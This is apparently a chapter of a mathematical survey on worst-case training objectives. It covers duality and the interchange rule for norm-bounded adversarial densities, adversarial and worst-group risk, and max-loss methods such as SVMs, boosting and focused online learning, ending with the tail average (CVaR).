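The threshold problem avoids all this because t has the same coefficient in every constraint, so raising t a little loosens all of them at once. In the example, the constraint at s = 0 is 0 ≥ 0 for every u and v, and nothing can loosen it. The threshold problem's compact domain and continuous loss are not enough to explain the difference, since the example also has a compact index set and continuous coefficients. In the dual, the only condition t imposes is that the weights sum to one. For a fixed θ, every probability distribution on the domain satisfies it,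 so the dual always has a feasible solution, and putting all the mass at the worst point closes the gap.

Without compactness, the two problems still have the same value, but a worst-case distribution may not exist. For example, the loss 1 − 1/x for x ≥ 1 has supremum 1 but is below 1 at every x, so its average is below 1 under every distribution. A distribution with all its mass at x = 1,000 gives an average of 0.999, and moving the mass further out brings the average as close to 1 as we like.

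## When the supremum can move inside the integral (1968 to 2023)

A worst-case distribution with all its mass at one point is exact but hard to use in training, because finding that point is the original problem. Moro and Chamon, who train neural networks to solve differential equations, allow only distributions that have a density ψ, a non-negative function on the domain with an integral of one. They also require the integral of ψ² to be finite. Mathematicians write L² for the set of all functions with a finite integral of the square, and ‖ψ‖, the norm of ψ, for the square root of that integral. With θ fixed and ℓ(z) short for ℓ(θ; z), the adversary's problem is now

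maximise ∫ ψ(z)ℓ(z) dz over ψ in L², subject to ψ ≥ 0 and ∫ψ = 1.

A density spreads its mass over a region, so an algorithm can draw samples from it. Moving the supremum over ψ inside the integral gives a formula for the best density, but this step is valid only under certain conditions.

### Supremum and essential supremum

Changing a function on a set of measure zero doesn't change its integral. If the loss is ℓ(x) = x on [0, 1], except that ℓ(1/2) = 5, then its supremum is 5, and a point mass at 1/2 has an expected loss of 5. But the value at 1/2 doesn't affect ∫ψℓ for any density ψ, so the supremum over densities is 1. This is the essential supremum of the loss, the smallest bound that the loss exceeds only on a set of measure zero.

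For a continuous loss, the worst-case loss and the essential supremum are usually equal. If the loss exceeds some number s at a point, it also exceeds s in a small neighbourhood of that point. If that neighbourhood has positive volume, the essential supremum is above s too. A loss that counts errors is not continuous, so the two can differ. For example, a classifier that is wrong only along a curve in the plane has a worst-case loss of 1 and an essential supremum of 0.

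The domain can also include parts with no volume. For example, a differential equation on a square usually comes with conditions on the boundary, which has no area, so a density on the square puts no mass there. Moro and Chamon use one density for the interior and another for the boundary.

We can also measure sets by their probability under the data distribution P instead of by volume. Boero and colleagues use this measure when they impose their limits at "almost every" data point.

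Densities can come as close to the essential supremum as we like. Call it M, suppose it is finite, and let S be the set of points where the loss is above M − ε. S has positive volume, since otherwise M − ε would already be a bound of the required kind. Let ψ be constant on S and zero elsewhere, with the constant equal to one divided by the volume of S. (If S has infinite volume, use a part of it with finite volume.) This ψ is a density, and

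∫ψℓ ≥ M − ε, while ∫ψℓ ≤ M for every density.

Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the supremum over densities is M. If the loss has no essential upper bound, applying the same construction to the sets where it exceeds 1, 2, 3 and so on shows that the supremum is infinite.

A density ψ can attain M only if the loss equals M on a set of positive volume. If ∫ψℓ = M, then ∫ψ(M − ℓ) = 0, so ψ must be zero at almost every point where the loss is below M. A loss with a single peak therefore has no optimal density.

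For the ψ just constructed, ‖ψ‖² is one over the volume of S, so it grows as S shrinks, and it grows very fast in high dimensions. Near a smooth peak where the loss is M minus the squared distance to the peak, S is a ball of radius √ε. Dividing ε by four halves the radius, which multiplies ‖ψ‖² by 4 in two dimensions and by about a million in twenty.

### Why linearity is not enough

Moro and Chamon derive the same dual with a shorter argument. For fixed θ, the Lagrangian is linear in the threshold t, so the worst-case loss is the value of a linear program, and they conclude that strong duality holds. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) use the same argument for the adversarial risk in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*. The conclusion is correct if we read the supremum as the essential supremum, but it does not follow from linearity.

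The earlier linear program with a duality gap, which minimises v subject to us² + vs ≥ 0 for s in [0, 1], shows why. Its value is still 0 if the inequality need only hold at almost every s, but multipliers in L² do no better than weights on single points. The Lagrangian's minimum over u is finite only if the multiplier ψ is zero almost everywhere, and then the minimum over v is −∞, so the gap is infinite.

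Slater's condition is the usual way to rule out such cases for convex problems. It requires a point that satisfies the inequality constraints with room to spare. With finitely many constraints, this means strict inequality in each. That is not enough in the example, where u = v = 1 gives strict inequality at every s above zero but the gap remains. When there is a constraint for every s, the slack is a function, here us² + vs, and it must stay non-negative after every sufficiently small change.

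In L², a change to a function can have a small norm and still be large at some points. Suppose the slack is 10 everywhere on [0, 1]. Subtracting 11 on an interval of length 0.0001 makes the slack −1 there. The norm of this change is 11 × √0.0001 = 0.11, and a shorter interval makes it as small as we like. The same construction works for any non-negative function in L² if we pick a region where the function is bounded, so every non-negative function has others arbitrarily close to it that are negative somewhere. The non-negative functions in L² therefore form a cone with an empty interior, and no t satisfies Slater's condition in this setting, however far above the losses it is.

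If we measure a change by its largest absolute value, the slack of 10 does have room, because every change smaller than 10 leaves it positive. For a bounded loss, any t above the supremum then satisfies Slater's condition. But Pennanen and Perkkiö (2017) recall in *Convex integral functionals of regular processes* that, for continuous functions on an interval measured this way, the multipliers are measures rather than densities. These measures can put mass on single points, so a standard duality theorem gives back the point masses we wanted to avoid. The set S avoids this problem by supplying densities that come within ε of the supremum, without a general theorem.

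### The interchange rule

The argument so far gives the value of the adversary's problem but no practical ψ, since building S requires knowing M. To get a formula, we want to choose ψ(z) at each point separately. Let f(z, u) be a cost that depends on a point z and a number u, and let F be a set of functions. The interchange rule is the equation

inf over ψ in F of ∫ f(z, ψ(z)) dz = ∫ inf over u of f(z, u) dz.

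The left side minimizes over whole functions, while the right side minimizes over numbers separately at each point. The left side is never smaller than the right side, because for any function we choose, the integrand at z is at least its infimum there. Bùi and Combettes (2023), in *Interchange Rules for Integral Functions*, stress that in general the right side is only a lower bound, so equality needs conditions.

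The rule goes back to R. T. Rockafellar's *Integrals Which Are Convex Functionals* (1968), which was motivated by problems in control theory, such as finding the curve that minimizes an integral. Rockafellar let the integrand take infinite values, so that a constraint on the curve could be expressed by making the integrand infinite wherever the curve violates it. His 1971 sequel also covered spaces of continuous functions. Valadier's *Convex Integrands on Souslin Locally Convex Spaces* (1975) extended the theory from functions whose values are ordinary vectors to functions with values in much larger spaces. Machine-learning papers tend to cite the version in Theorem 14.60 of the textbook *Variational Analysis* by Rockafellar and Roger Wets. Bùi and Combettes derive these versions and several others from a single theorem.

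One condition is that the cost f must be measurable in z and u together and regular enough in u. It is sufficient that f is continuous in u for every z and measurable in z for every u. Pennanen and Perkkiö note that we may also set the cost to +∞ outside a closed set of allowed values, if the set varies measurably with z. A suitable cost is called a normal integrand. In their definition, Bùi and Combettes require a countable list of measurable functions whose values at each z come arbitrarily close to every point in the epigraph of f(z, ·), the set of points on or above its graph. The infimum over all u is then an infimum over a countable list, so it is a measurable function of z and we can integrate it.

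The set F must be decomposable, which means that replacing any member's values on any set of finite measure with those of any bounded measurable function gives another member. L² is decomposable because the square of a bounded function has a finite integral over a set of finite measure. The set of continuous functions is not decomposable, because the replacement can create a jump. Bùi and Combettes weaken the requirement slightly, so that F need only be a vector space containing every bounded measurable function that is zero outside a set of finite measure.

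Finally, at least one function u in F must make the integral of f(z, u(z)) less than +∞. This condition usually holds, so it is easy to overlook. It fails, for example, when f(z, u) = |u − 1/z| on (0, 1] and F = L². At each z, f has its minimum value of 0 at u = 1/z, so the right side is 0. But 1/z has an infinite integral on this interval, while every function in L² has a finite one. The integral of f(z, u(z)) is therefore +∞ for every u in F, and so the left side is +∞.

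For the proof, we assume for simplicity that the domain has finite volume and the right side is finite. We start from a member ψ₀ of F whose cost integral is not +∞. At each z we pick a number u(z) whose cost is within ε of the infimum, and regularity lets us choose u measurably. Since u may be unbounded and may not belong to F, we use it only on the set A where |u(z)| ≤ n, and use ψ₀ elsewhere. The resulting function is in F by decomposability. As n grows, A fills the domain, and the contribution of ψ₀ from outside A goes to zero because its positive part has a finite integral. In the limit, the total cost exceeds the right side by at most ε times the domain's volume, and ε was arbitrary.

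Changing the sign of f gives the version for suprema, which needs at least one function whose integral is not −∞. Bùi and Combettes also show that if the common value in the version for infima is not −∞, a function in F attains it exactly when it minimises the cost at almost every point. An optimal function, if there is one, can therefore be computed point by point.

### Taking the normalisation out of the way

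The adversary's problem does not meet these conditions as it stands, because the set of probability densities is not decomposable. For example, changing the uniform density on [0, 1] to 3 on the left half gives a bounded, non-negative function that integrates to 2, so it is no longer a density. Exchanging the supremum and the integral anyway would let the adversary maximize uℓ(z) over u ≥ 0 separately at each point, and this supremum is infinite wherever the loss is positive.

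Non-negativity causes no such trouble, because it restricts one value at a time, so we can set the integrand to −∞ wherever u is negative. This step is necessary because the set of non-negative functions in L² is not decomposable. Moro and Chamon, and also Robey and colleagues, call it decomposable, but replacing some of a function's values by −1 takes it out of the set. With the constraint inside the integrand, the exchange takes place over all of L², and the result is the same.

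Normalisation ties all the values together, so it cannot go into the integrand. It can go into a Lagrangian. Attach a multiplier t to the condition ∫ψ = 1 and the adversary's objective becomes

t + ∫ ψ(z)(ℓ(z) − t) dz.

The supremum can now move inside the integral, because ψ = 0 gives the integral a finite value. At each point the adversary maximises u(ℓ(z) − t) over u ≥ 0, and the supremum is 0 if ℓ(z) ≤ t and +∞ otherwise. The total is therefore t if the loss is at most t at almost every point, and +∞ if not. Minimising over t gives the epigraph form, with "almost every" in place of "every", so the multiplier t on the normalisation is the epigraph threshold.

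This confirms the duality from the other side but still gives no useful ψ. At t = M the best u is 0 wherever the loss is below M, and it is undetermined where the loss equals M. What is missing is a reason not to concentrate the mass without limit. Moro and Chamon and Robey and colleagues supply one by limiting the norm:

maximise ∫ψℓ, subject to ψ ≥ 0, ∫ψ = 1 and ‖ψ‖² ≤ c.

Every density in L² has a finite norm and so satisfies the bound once c is large enough. The value therefore rises to the essential supremum as c goes to infinity. The smallest possible c is 1/V, where V is the volume of the domain, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖ψ‖² ≥ 1/V for every density. Only the uniform density reaches this minimum, so at c = 1/V the value is the average loss over the domain.

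For c above 1/V there is no duality gap. Only two scalar constraints remain outside the integrand, one fixing the integral of ψ and one bounding its norm, so the empty interior of the cone no longer matters. Strong duality holds if some non-negative function still satisfies both constraints after any small change to the required integral and the norm bound, and a multiple of the uniform density does.

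Csiszár and Matúš (2012), in *Generalized Minimizers of Convex Integral Functionals, Bregman Distance, Pythagorean Identities*, study a broad class of such problems, in which we minimise a strictly convex cost over non-negative functions with finitely many prescribed integrals. They show that the duality gap is zero if the optimal value is not −∞ and some strictly positive function has the prescribed integrals. The dual is a search over finitely many numbers instead of functions.

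With a multiplier γ ≥ 0 for the norm, the Lagrangian is

t + γc + ∫ [ψ(z)(ℓ(z) − t) − γψ(z)²] dz.

The penalty γψ² has to come with a minus sign. Moro and Chamon print a plus in this step, which would let the adversary gain without limit by raising ψ, though their final formula agrees with the one that Robey and colleagues derive with a minus. After the exchange, the task at each point is to maximise u(ℓ(z) − t) − γu² over u ≥ 0. The derivative is zero at u = (ℓ(z) − t)/(2γ). If that is negative, the best choice is u = 0. Writing [a]₊ for the larger of a and 0, we get

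ψ(z) = [ℓ(z) − t]₊ / (2γ).

Points with a loss below t have no weight, and above t the weight rises in proportion to the excess. The maximum at each point is [ℓ(z) − t]₊²/(4γ), so the dual function is

t + γc + ‖[ℓ − t]₊‖² / (4γ).

Minimising over γ gives γ = ‖[ℓ − t]₊‖/(2√c), and the value of the adversary's problem is

min over t of t + √c · ‖[ℓ − t]₊‖.

The derivative with respect to t is zero exactly when ψ integrates to one. No density within the norm bound gives a larger expected loss. For any such density ψ and any t, the expected loss is t + ∫ψ(ℓ − t) ≤ t + ∫ψ[ℓ − t]₊ ≤ t + √c‖[ℓ − t]₊‖, where the second inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz.

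The result is a softened version of the epigraph form, which allows no loss above t. Losses may now exceed t, but the objective adds a penalty of √c times the norm of the excess. As c grows, the penalty grows and t moves up towards the essential supremum. If the loss has a flat top of positive volume v, t reaches the essential supremum at c = 1/v, where the uniform density on the flat top attains the maximum. Increasing c further does not change the value.

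The choice of t matters a lot in practice. Setting t = 0 makes ψ proportional to the loss, and Robey and colleagues describe this ψ as an over-smoothed version of the optimal distribution. The expected loss under it is ∫ℓ²/∫ℓ. Suppose the loss is 1 on a hundredth of the domain and 0.1 everywhere else. The average loss is 0.109, and setting t = 0 raises it only to 0.18. With t = 0.1, ψ is zero wherever the loss is 0.1, so the expected loss is 1. Several training methods sample from a ψ of this kind.

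### A loss that is never quite reached

The loss ℓ(x) = x on [0, 1] shows all the quantities at once. For t between 0 and 1, the density is zero below t and rises in a straight line above it. Normalisation requires 2γ = (1 − t)²/2, so

ψ(x) = 2(x − t)/(1 − t)² for x ≥ t.

The density ψ is a triangle on [t, 1] with its peak at x = 1. Its mean is two-thirds of the way from t to 1, so the expected loss is (2 + t)/3. Integrating ψ² gives ‖ψ‖² = 4/(3(1 − t)).

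| Threshold t | ‖ψ‖² | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 0.833 |
| 0.9 | 13.3 | 0.967 |
| 0.99 | 133 | 0.997 |

In terms of the bound c, the expected loss is 1 − 4/(9c), so halving its shortfall from the supremum of 1 requires doubling c. The expected loss approaches 1 as t goes to 1, but no density attains it. At every fixed x below 1, ψ(x) is zero once t has passed x, so the densities converge to zero there, and the zero function is not a density. In the limit, all the mass is at the single point x = 1.

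For c between 1 and 4/3, the best t is zero or negative, and almost every point has some weight. The value is then 1/2 + √((c − 1)/12), where 1/2 is the mean of the loss and 1/12 is its variance under the uniform distribution. For any bounded, non-constant loss on a domain of volume 1, the adversary's value is likewise the mean plus √(c − 1) standard deviations when c is slightly above 1. The objective therefore penalises the spread of the loss when the adversary's budget is small, and resembles the worst case only when the budget is large.

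The triangle is slightly better than the flat density on S. With the same norm, a flat density on the interval from 1 − 1/c to 1 has an expected loss of 1 − 1/(2c), which is 0.9625 at c = 13.3, compared with 0.9667 for the triangle. If we limit the height of ψ instead of its norm, flat densities are the best choice, and they lead to tail averages.

The shape of the density depends on the penalty. Csiszár and Matúš list both u² and u ln u, the integrand of negative entropy, among the typical choices. If we subtract γψ ln ψ instead of γψ², the same exchange gives a density proportional to exp(ℓ(z)/γ), and on a domain of volume 1 the penalised value is γ ln ∫exp(ℓ/γ). This is the tilted loss of Li and colleagues, with a tilt of 1/γ. For ℓ(x) = x and γ = 0.1, the expected loss under this density is 0.90 and the penalised value is 0.77. Unlike the squared penalty, the entropy penalty gives every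 point positive density, however low its loss.

### Choosing a perturbation for every example

The interchange rule has another valid use, in the adversarial risk R. Write δ for the attacker's shift of an input x and Δ for the set of allowed shifts. Suppose that Δ is closed and bounded and that the loss is continuous in δ. The rule then gives

E[ sup over δ in Δ of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ] = sup over rules δ(·) of E[ ℓ(θ; x + δ(x, y), y) ].

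A rule is any measurable function that assigns a shift in Δ to each example. On the left, the attacker finds the worst shift for each example. On the right, the attacker commits in advance to one rule for the whole population. The two attackers are equally powerful because the rule can assign a different shift to each example. The restriction to Δ goes into the integrand, and the loss is non-negative, so no integral can be −∞.

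Suppose x is uniform on [0, 1], the loss is (x + δ − 1/2)², and δ may be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. Without an attack, the average loss is 1/12 (about 0.083). The best rule for choosing δ from x adds 0.1 to inputs above 1/2 and subtracts 0.1 from those below, which raises the average to 0.143. Maximizing the loss at each input separately and then averaging gives the same value. An attacker who must use the same δ for all inputs can raise the average only to 0.093.

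The best rule jumps at x = 1/2. A continuous rule can make the switch as steep as needed, so its average can come arbitrarily close to 0.143. But if the only allowed shifts are −0.1 and 0.1, a continuous rule cannot switch between them, so it must be constant and its best average is again 0.093. Pennanen and Perkkiö point out that the interchange rule does not apply directly to continuous functions because the space they form is not decomposable.

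Robey and colleagues go further and let the attacker choose a density over shifts for each example, written λ(δ | x, y). Their epigraph form gives each example its own threshold t(x, y) and minimises the average threshold. These separate thresholds distinguish R from the worst-case loss W. If one constant t had to cover all examples and shifts, the smallest possible t would be the supremum over all of them instead of the average of each example's supremum over shifts.

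The thresholds lead to two exchanges, and normalisation affects them differently. Each density must integrate to one over the shifts, separately for each example. From the point of view of the examples this is a condition at a single point, like non-negativity, so we can move the supremum inside the average over examples without any Lagrangian. Robey and colleagues justify this by showing that if we take one family of densities for some examples and another family for the rest, the result is again a valid family. Inside a single example, normalisation ties all the shifts together, and there the multiplier is necessary. The result is the formula from before, one example at a time:

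λ(δ | x, y) = [ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) − t(x, y)]₊ / (2γ(x, y)).

In the first exchange, the value chosen at each example is a whole density, not a vector of numbers. The textbook theorem that Robey and colleagues cite covers vectors, but Valadier's extension and Bùi and Combettes's theorem both cover functions with values in L².

Robey and colleagues conclude from their results that finding the worst shift is not essential for solving the robust problem. That is true of the optimal value, which densities can approach without using a point mass. But the proof of their formula for λ starts from a density that attains the maximum, and for a loss like ℓ(x) = x no such density exists. λ instead solves the problem with a bound on the norm, and the value of that problem is strictly below the largest loss whenever the loss has a single peak. The gap depends on the bound, and near a smooth peak in many dimensions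 it takes an enormous norm to get close. For images, where a shift has thousands of coordinates, a density with a moderate norm may be well short of the worst case.

### Where the exchange fails

The simplest example where the interchange fails is a set F that contains only constants. Suppose we want to predict x on [0, 1] under squared loss. At each x the best prediction is x itself, so the integral of the pointwise minima is 0. The best constant is 1/2, and its average loss is 1/12. The set of constants is not decomposable, because changing a constant's value on part of the interval gives a function that is no longer constant.

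The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The straight lines a + bx are not decomposable either, but the exchange gives the right answer for this problem because the pointwise minimiser is a line. With x² in place of x, the exchange would give the wrong answer.

Neural networks are closer to the constants than to L². All outputs of a network depend on the same parameters θ, so we cannot in general change its answers on one region and leave the others alone. If the output is continuous in the input, as it is for most architectures, no parameters at all can reproduce the jump that a replacement creates. The exchange over θ therefore gives only a lower bound:

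min over θ of ∫ ℓ(θ; z) dz ≥ ∫ min over θ of ℓ(θ; z) dz.

The right side fits a separate model to every data point. If θ is a single number and the targets are 0, 0, 0 and 10, the left side averages 18.75 over the four points and the right side is 0.

A large network can approximate any function in L² closely, so it can make the gap small when the cost is an average. But L² closeness is also an average, so two functions can be very close in L² and still differ by 10 on a tiny region. The approximation therefore does not bound the worst-case loss. Density formulas avoid this problem by making the exchange over ψ with θ held fixed. If the adversary is itself a neural network that generates difficult inputs, the problem returns in the adversary's approximation. The inputs it finds give a lower bound on the true worst case, which may be loose.

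The worst-group loss G involves a similar restriction. Suppose two groups of users rate a chatbot's answers to the same two prompts, which are equally common. One group's loss is 0 on the first prompt and 2 on the second, and the other group's losses are the reverse. Each group has an average loss of 1, so G = 1. Averaging the larger loss on each prompt gives 2. In general, the largest group average is at most the average of the largest group loss on each prompt, and the two are equal only if one group has the largest loss on almost every prompt.

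The reason is again that the space of constant functions is not decomposable. In G the adversary must pick one group for the whole population, whereas the average of the maximum allows a different group for every prompt. A training loop that picks the worst group separately in each small batch, then averages over batches, therefore minimises a quantity that is at least G and usually larger. In the example, with one prompt per batch, that quantity is 2.

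## Maximum training loss, outliers and tail averages (from the 1990s)

The support vector machine and AdaBoost, two well-known classification methods of the 1990s, both minimise a worst-case loss over the training set, which is a finite list of n examples. Each example has an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is 1 or −1. A classifier gets an example right if its output has the same sign as the label.

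### The largest margin

A linear classifier outputs θ·x, the sum of the input's features weighted by the entries of θ. The product yᵢ(θ·xᵢ) is the example's margin. It is positive if the classifier is right, and if θ has length 1, it is the distance from xᵢ to the boundary between the two classes. The hard-margin support vector machine looks for the θ that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. As Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Inside the Ball*, point out, this amounts to minimising a maximum of linear losses, with the negative margin as the loss:

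minimise over ‖θ‖ ≤ 1 the maximum over i of −yᵢ(θ·xᵢ).

Textbooks usually fix the smallest margin at 1 and minimise the length of θ instead. If some linear classifier separates the two classes, this gives the same boundary.

The dual problem is to choose weights ψ on the examples that maximize the minimum weighted loss over θ. For fixed weights, the best θ points along the vector Σψᵢyᵢxᵢ, and the resulting loss is minus the length of that vector. The optimal weights therefore make the vector as short as possible.

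In an example we use again below, multiplying each input by its label gives one of two vectors: (0.01, 1), which is common, or (0.01, −0.02), which is rare. The weighted average is shortest when the second coordinates cancel, which requires a weight of 1/51 on the common vector and 50/51 on the rare one. The average then has length 0.01, and θ = (1, 0) is optimal because it gives both vectors a margin of exactly 0.01. The weights would be the same whether the rare vector made up one example in a hundred or one in a million.

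By complementary slackness, only examples at the smallest margin, called support vectors, can have positive weight.

### Boosting as a game

A weak learner is an algorithm that does slightly better than guessing: for any weighting of the training examples, it returns a rule whose weighted error is at most 1/2 − γ, for some fixed γ > 0. Boosting combines many such rules into one classifier that makes no mistakes on the training set. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, explain boosting as a game in which the booster chooses weights for the examples and the weak learner responds with a rule.

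Suppose there are three examples and three rules, and each rule is wrong on a different example. Every rule has a maximum loss of 1, but a majority vote of the three is right on every example. If we pick a rule uniformly at random, the expected loss on each example is 1/3. No other mixture has a lower maximum expected loss, because each rule has an average loss of 1/3 over the three examples.

For every weighting of the examples, some rule has a weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ. The general argument applies von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that one fixed mixture of rules then errs on each example with probability at most 1/2 − γ. On each example, more than half of the mixture is therefore right, so a vote weighted by the mixture makes no mistakes. In this game the model is the mixture, its loss at an example is the share of the mixture that errs there, and boosting minimises the maximum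 of that loss.

The algorithm approximates the mixture by repeated play:

1. Give all examples equal weight.
2. Get a rule from the weak learner under the current weights.
3. Multiply the weight of each example that the rule gets right by a factor below 1, rescale the weights so that they sum to one, and go back to step 2.
4. After T rounds, take a majority vote of the rules.

The booster weights the examples to make the learner's accuracy low. Freund and Schapire proved that, with a suitable factor, the learner's average accuracy over T rounds exceeds what the best fixed weighting would have given over the same rounds by at most an error term of √(2 ln n/T) + ln n/T. The best fixed weighting puts everything on the example that the fewest rules got right. The learner's accuracy is at least 1/2 + γ in every round, so even on that example the share of correct rules is at least 1/2 + γ minus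 the error term. Once the error term is below γ, the majority is right on every example. About 4 ln n/γ² rounds are enough, or some 2,760 for 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1.

AdaBoost is a refinement that does not require γ in advance. It gives a rule hₜ with weighted error eₜ a vote of αₜ = ½ ln(1/eₜ − 1), then multiplies the weight of each example by exp(−αₜyᵢhₜ(xᵢ)). Each example's weight is then proportional to exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)), where F = Σₜ αₜhₜ is the sum of the votes so far. This αₜ minimizes Σᵢ exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) after hₜ is added. The logarithm of this sum is at least the largest value of −yᵢF(xᵢ) and exceeds it by at most ln n, so AdaBoost reduces a smooth approximation to the maximum loss, again with the negative margin as the loss. When the sum falls below 1, every training example is classified correctly.

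### Why most people minimise the average

When zero loss is attainable, the average and maximum loss have the same minimisers, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. But training usually stops before the loss reaches zero, and approximate minimisers of the two can be very different. A classifier with an error rate of 0.1% on a million training examples makes 1,000 mistakes, which may all be on the same kind of input.

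In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Yonatan Wexler list three reasons why most people minimise the average anyway, especially in deep learning:

- The average is cheap to minimise. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random example and moves θ a little against the gradient of that example's loss. On average over the draws, this is a step against the gradient of the average loss. The gradient of the maximum is the gradient at the worst example, and finding that example means computing all n losses.
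- Fitting the training set more exactly may not help on new data. A standard bound on the error on new data has a term of order V/n, where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class of classifiers is. Once the training error is below V/n, reducing it further hardly improves the bound.
- A single outlier can make the minimiser of the maximum loss meaningless.

### Sampling the hard examples

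Their answer to the first objection is an algorithm called Focused Online Learning. Like boosting, it keeps a weight ψᵢ for every example, but it updates the model after each draw. One step goes as follows:

1. With probability 1/2, draw an example uniformly. Otherwise draw one according to the weights. Example i then has probability pᵢ = ψᵢ/2 + 1/(2n).
2. Take one ordinary training step on that example, for example a step of SGD.
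3. Multiply the example's weight by exp(ηℓ/pᵢ), where ℓ is its loss before the step and η = 1/(2n), and rescale the weights.

Dividing by pᵢ compensates for updating only the drawn example. An example with half the probability gets twice the exponent for the same loss when it is drawn, so on average every exponent is η times the example's loss. The uniform draws keep pᵢ above 1/(2n), so the exponent never exceeds 1 if losses lie between 0 and 1. A binary tree of partial sums lets the algorithm draw an example and update its weight in about log₂ n operations, or about 20 for a million examples.

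The guarantee requires a learner whose total loss is at most some number C on any sequence of examples, however long. After T steps, with T at least 8C/ε and of order n log(n/δ)/ε, we randomly select about log(n/δ)/ε of the models produced along the way. With probability at least 1 − δ, their average loss is then at most ε on every training example. (The theorem states that T grows as 1/ε, but one step in the printed proof requires 1/ε².) For classification, ε = 0.49 is enough, because a majority vote of the selected models is then right on every training example. With ε fixed, the discrepancy in the proof changes only a constant. If the learner is the Perceptron, an algorithm for linear classifiers, the procedure takes on the order of n + C steps, up to logarithmic factors, compared with nC for SGD.

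### When a perfect fit helps on new data

The second objection does not hold for the two vectors from the support vector machine. Suppose the rare vector (0.01, −0.02) makes up 1% of the data and labels are 1 or −1 with equal probability. There are then only four possible examples, and a sample of 876 contains all four with probability at least 95%. Any linear classifier that fits such a sample perfectly also classifies all new data correctly.

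SGD takes much longer to find one. With the usual hinge loss, which is zero for margins of at least 1, each correction adds a multiple of the example's vector to θ. After k corrections on the common vector and r on the rare one, θ is proportional to k(0.01, 1) + r(0.01, −0.02), whatever the step size. It classifies the rare vector correctly only if r is more than 39.8 times k. The first example is almost always a common one, so k is at least 1, and SGD needs at least 40 corrections on rare examples, which takes about 4,000 draws.

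In general, if the rare vector has frequency ε and the small coordinate is α, SGD needs on the order of 1/(αε) steps and Focused Online Learning only 1/α + 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. SGD could also learn from the 876 examples by making five or more passes over them. In a single pass, it needs more examples because each step uses a new one.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler also proved a more general result for data that mix typical and rare examples, with a share λ of rare ones. To get an error of at most ε on both kinds, the obvious requirement is of order V/(λε) examples, so that the rare ones alone are enough to learn from. But the typical examples already rule out most classifiers, and the rare ones need only decide among the rest. If the remaining classifiers have VC dimension V′, and none of them has an error on the rare kind between ε and some larger number c, then the number of examples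 needed is of order

V log(1/ε)/ε + V′ log(1/c)/(cλ).

Their example is a face detector. It learns what eyes, noses and mouths look like from typical pictures. It learns that a face needs all of these features from a few pictures of things like watermelons, which have an oval shape and something like eyes. If four features remain in question, V′ is 4, and a wrong choice might fail on an eighth of the rare pictures, so c = 1/8. With V = 1,000 and ε = λ = 0.01, the formula gives about 470,000 examples instead of 10 million, ignoring constants.

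The saving depends on the gap between ε and c. If some classifiers are only slightly worse than ε on the rare kind, c is close to ε and much of the saving disappears. The theorem also holds for any classifier with zero training error, regardless of the training objective. It therefore supports fitting the rare examples completely, and minimizing the maximum loss is relevant because it achieves that fit sooner.

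Their experiment tested this on face detection, with 28-by-28-pixel crops from photographs and a small convolutional network of 710,642 weights. To guarantee that zero training error was attainable, they first trained a network with SGD and kept only the crops it labelled correctly, about 28,000 faces and 246,000 other crops. They used a tenth of these for testing.

| | Passes over the data | Training error | Test error |
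| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focused Online Learning | about 30 | 0 | 0.14% |
| SGD on the average loss | 14,000 | 0.13% | 0.35% |

At an error of 0.13%, only about one example in 760 is still useful for training, so most of SGD's batches of 64 contain none. In Focused Online Learning, about half of every batch is hard examples. AdaBoost with SGD as its learner was slightly faster, reaching zero training error after 20 passes, but its classifier was a vote of ten networks and took ten times as long to run. The last network from Focused Online Learning had zero training error by itself.

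The gap is large, but two features of the design probably widen it. The learning rate followed a fixed schedule and had fallen to about a six-hundredth of its starting value by the end of SGD's 14,000 passes, which may be part of why SGD stalled. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler also removed every crop that the first network got wrong, including most of the mislabelled crops that the third objection is about.

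### Outliers

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler accept the third objection and offer two known remedies. Both assume there are fewer outliers than rare examples, since otherwise no method could fit the rare examples while ignoring the outliers.

The first remedy is to train on a small random subsample, in the hope that it contains rare examples but no outliers. With k outliers among n examples, a subsample of n/(100k) examples misses all the outliers about 99% of the time. Their theorem guarantees that the subsample also contains enough rare examples, with a total failure probability of at most 3%, if the full data set has about 4,600 rare examples per outlier. In a data set with 1% rare examples, this allows only about two outliers per million examples.

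The other remedy excludes up to K examples as outliers and minimises the maximum loss over the rest. On the running example with targets 0, 0, 0 and 10, setting K = 1 removes the 10 and gives θ = 0, with zero loss on the remaining examples. This is the right result if the 10 is a typing error, but otherwise the model ignores a real user. Choosing which examples to drop is a hard combinatorial problem, so Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler suggest replacing it with slack variables, which subtract between 0 and 1 from each example's loss and sum to at most K.

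Hu and colleagues write that losses that depend on the ranking of the individual losses resist outliers better than losses that ignore it. This depends on which ranks are used. The maximum uses only the top-ranked loss and is the least resistant of all. An average of the second- to tenth-largest losses does resist a single outlier, because the largest loss has no effect on it, but for the same reason it can ignore a minority group with only one example.

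### The tail average

Instead of limiting the total slack, we can charge for it. In the epigraph form, allow the loss of example i to exceed t by an amount sᵢ, at a price of 1/(qn) per unit, where q is a fraction between 0 and 1:

minimise t + Σsᵢ/(qn), subject to ℓᵢ ≤ t + sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The cheapest slack that satisfies the constraint is the excess [ℓᵢ − t]₊. For a fixed θ, the optimal value is therefore

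min over t of t + E[ℓ − t]₊/q,

where E is the average over the training set. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived this formula for investors, for whom the loss is the money a portfolio loses. Its value is the average of the worst fraction q of the losses. Finance calls it the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, and common choices of q are 10%, 5% and 1%.

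Raising t by a small amount increases the first term of the formula by that amount and decreases the second by the same amount times P(ℓ > t)/q. The two changes cancel when exactly a fraction q of the losses exceeds t. At that t, E[ℓ − t]₊/q is the average excess of those losses over t, and adding t gives their average.

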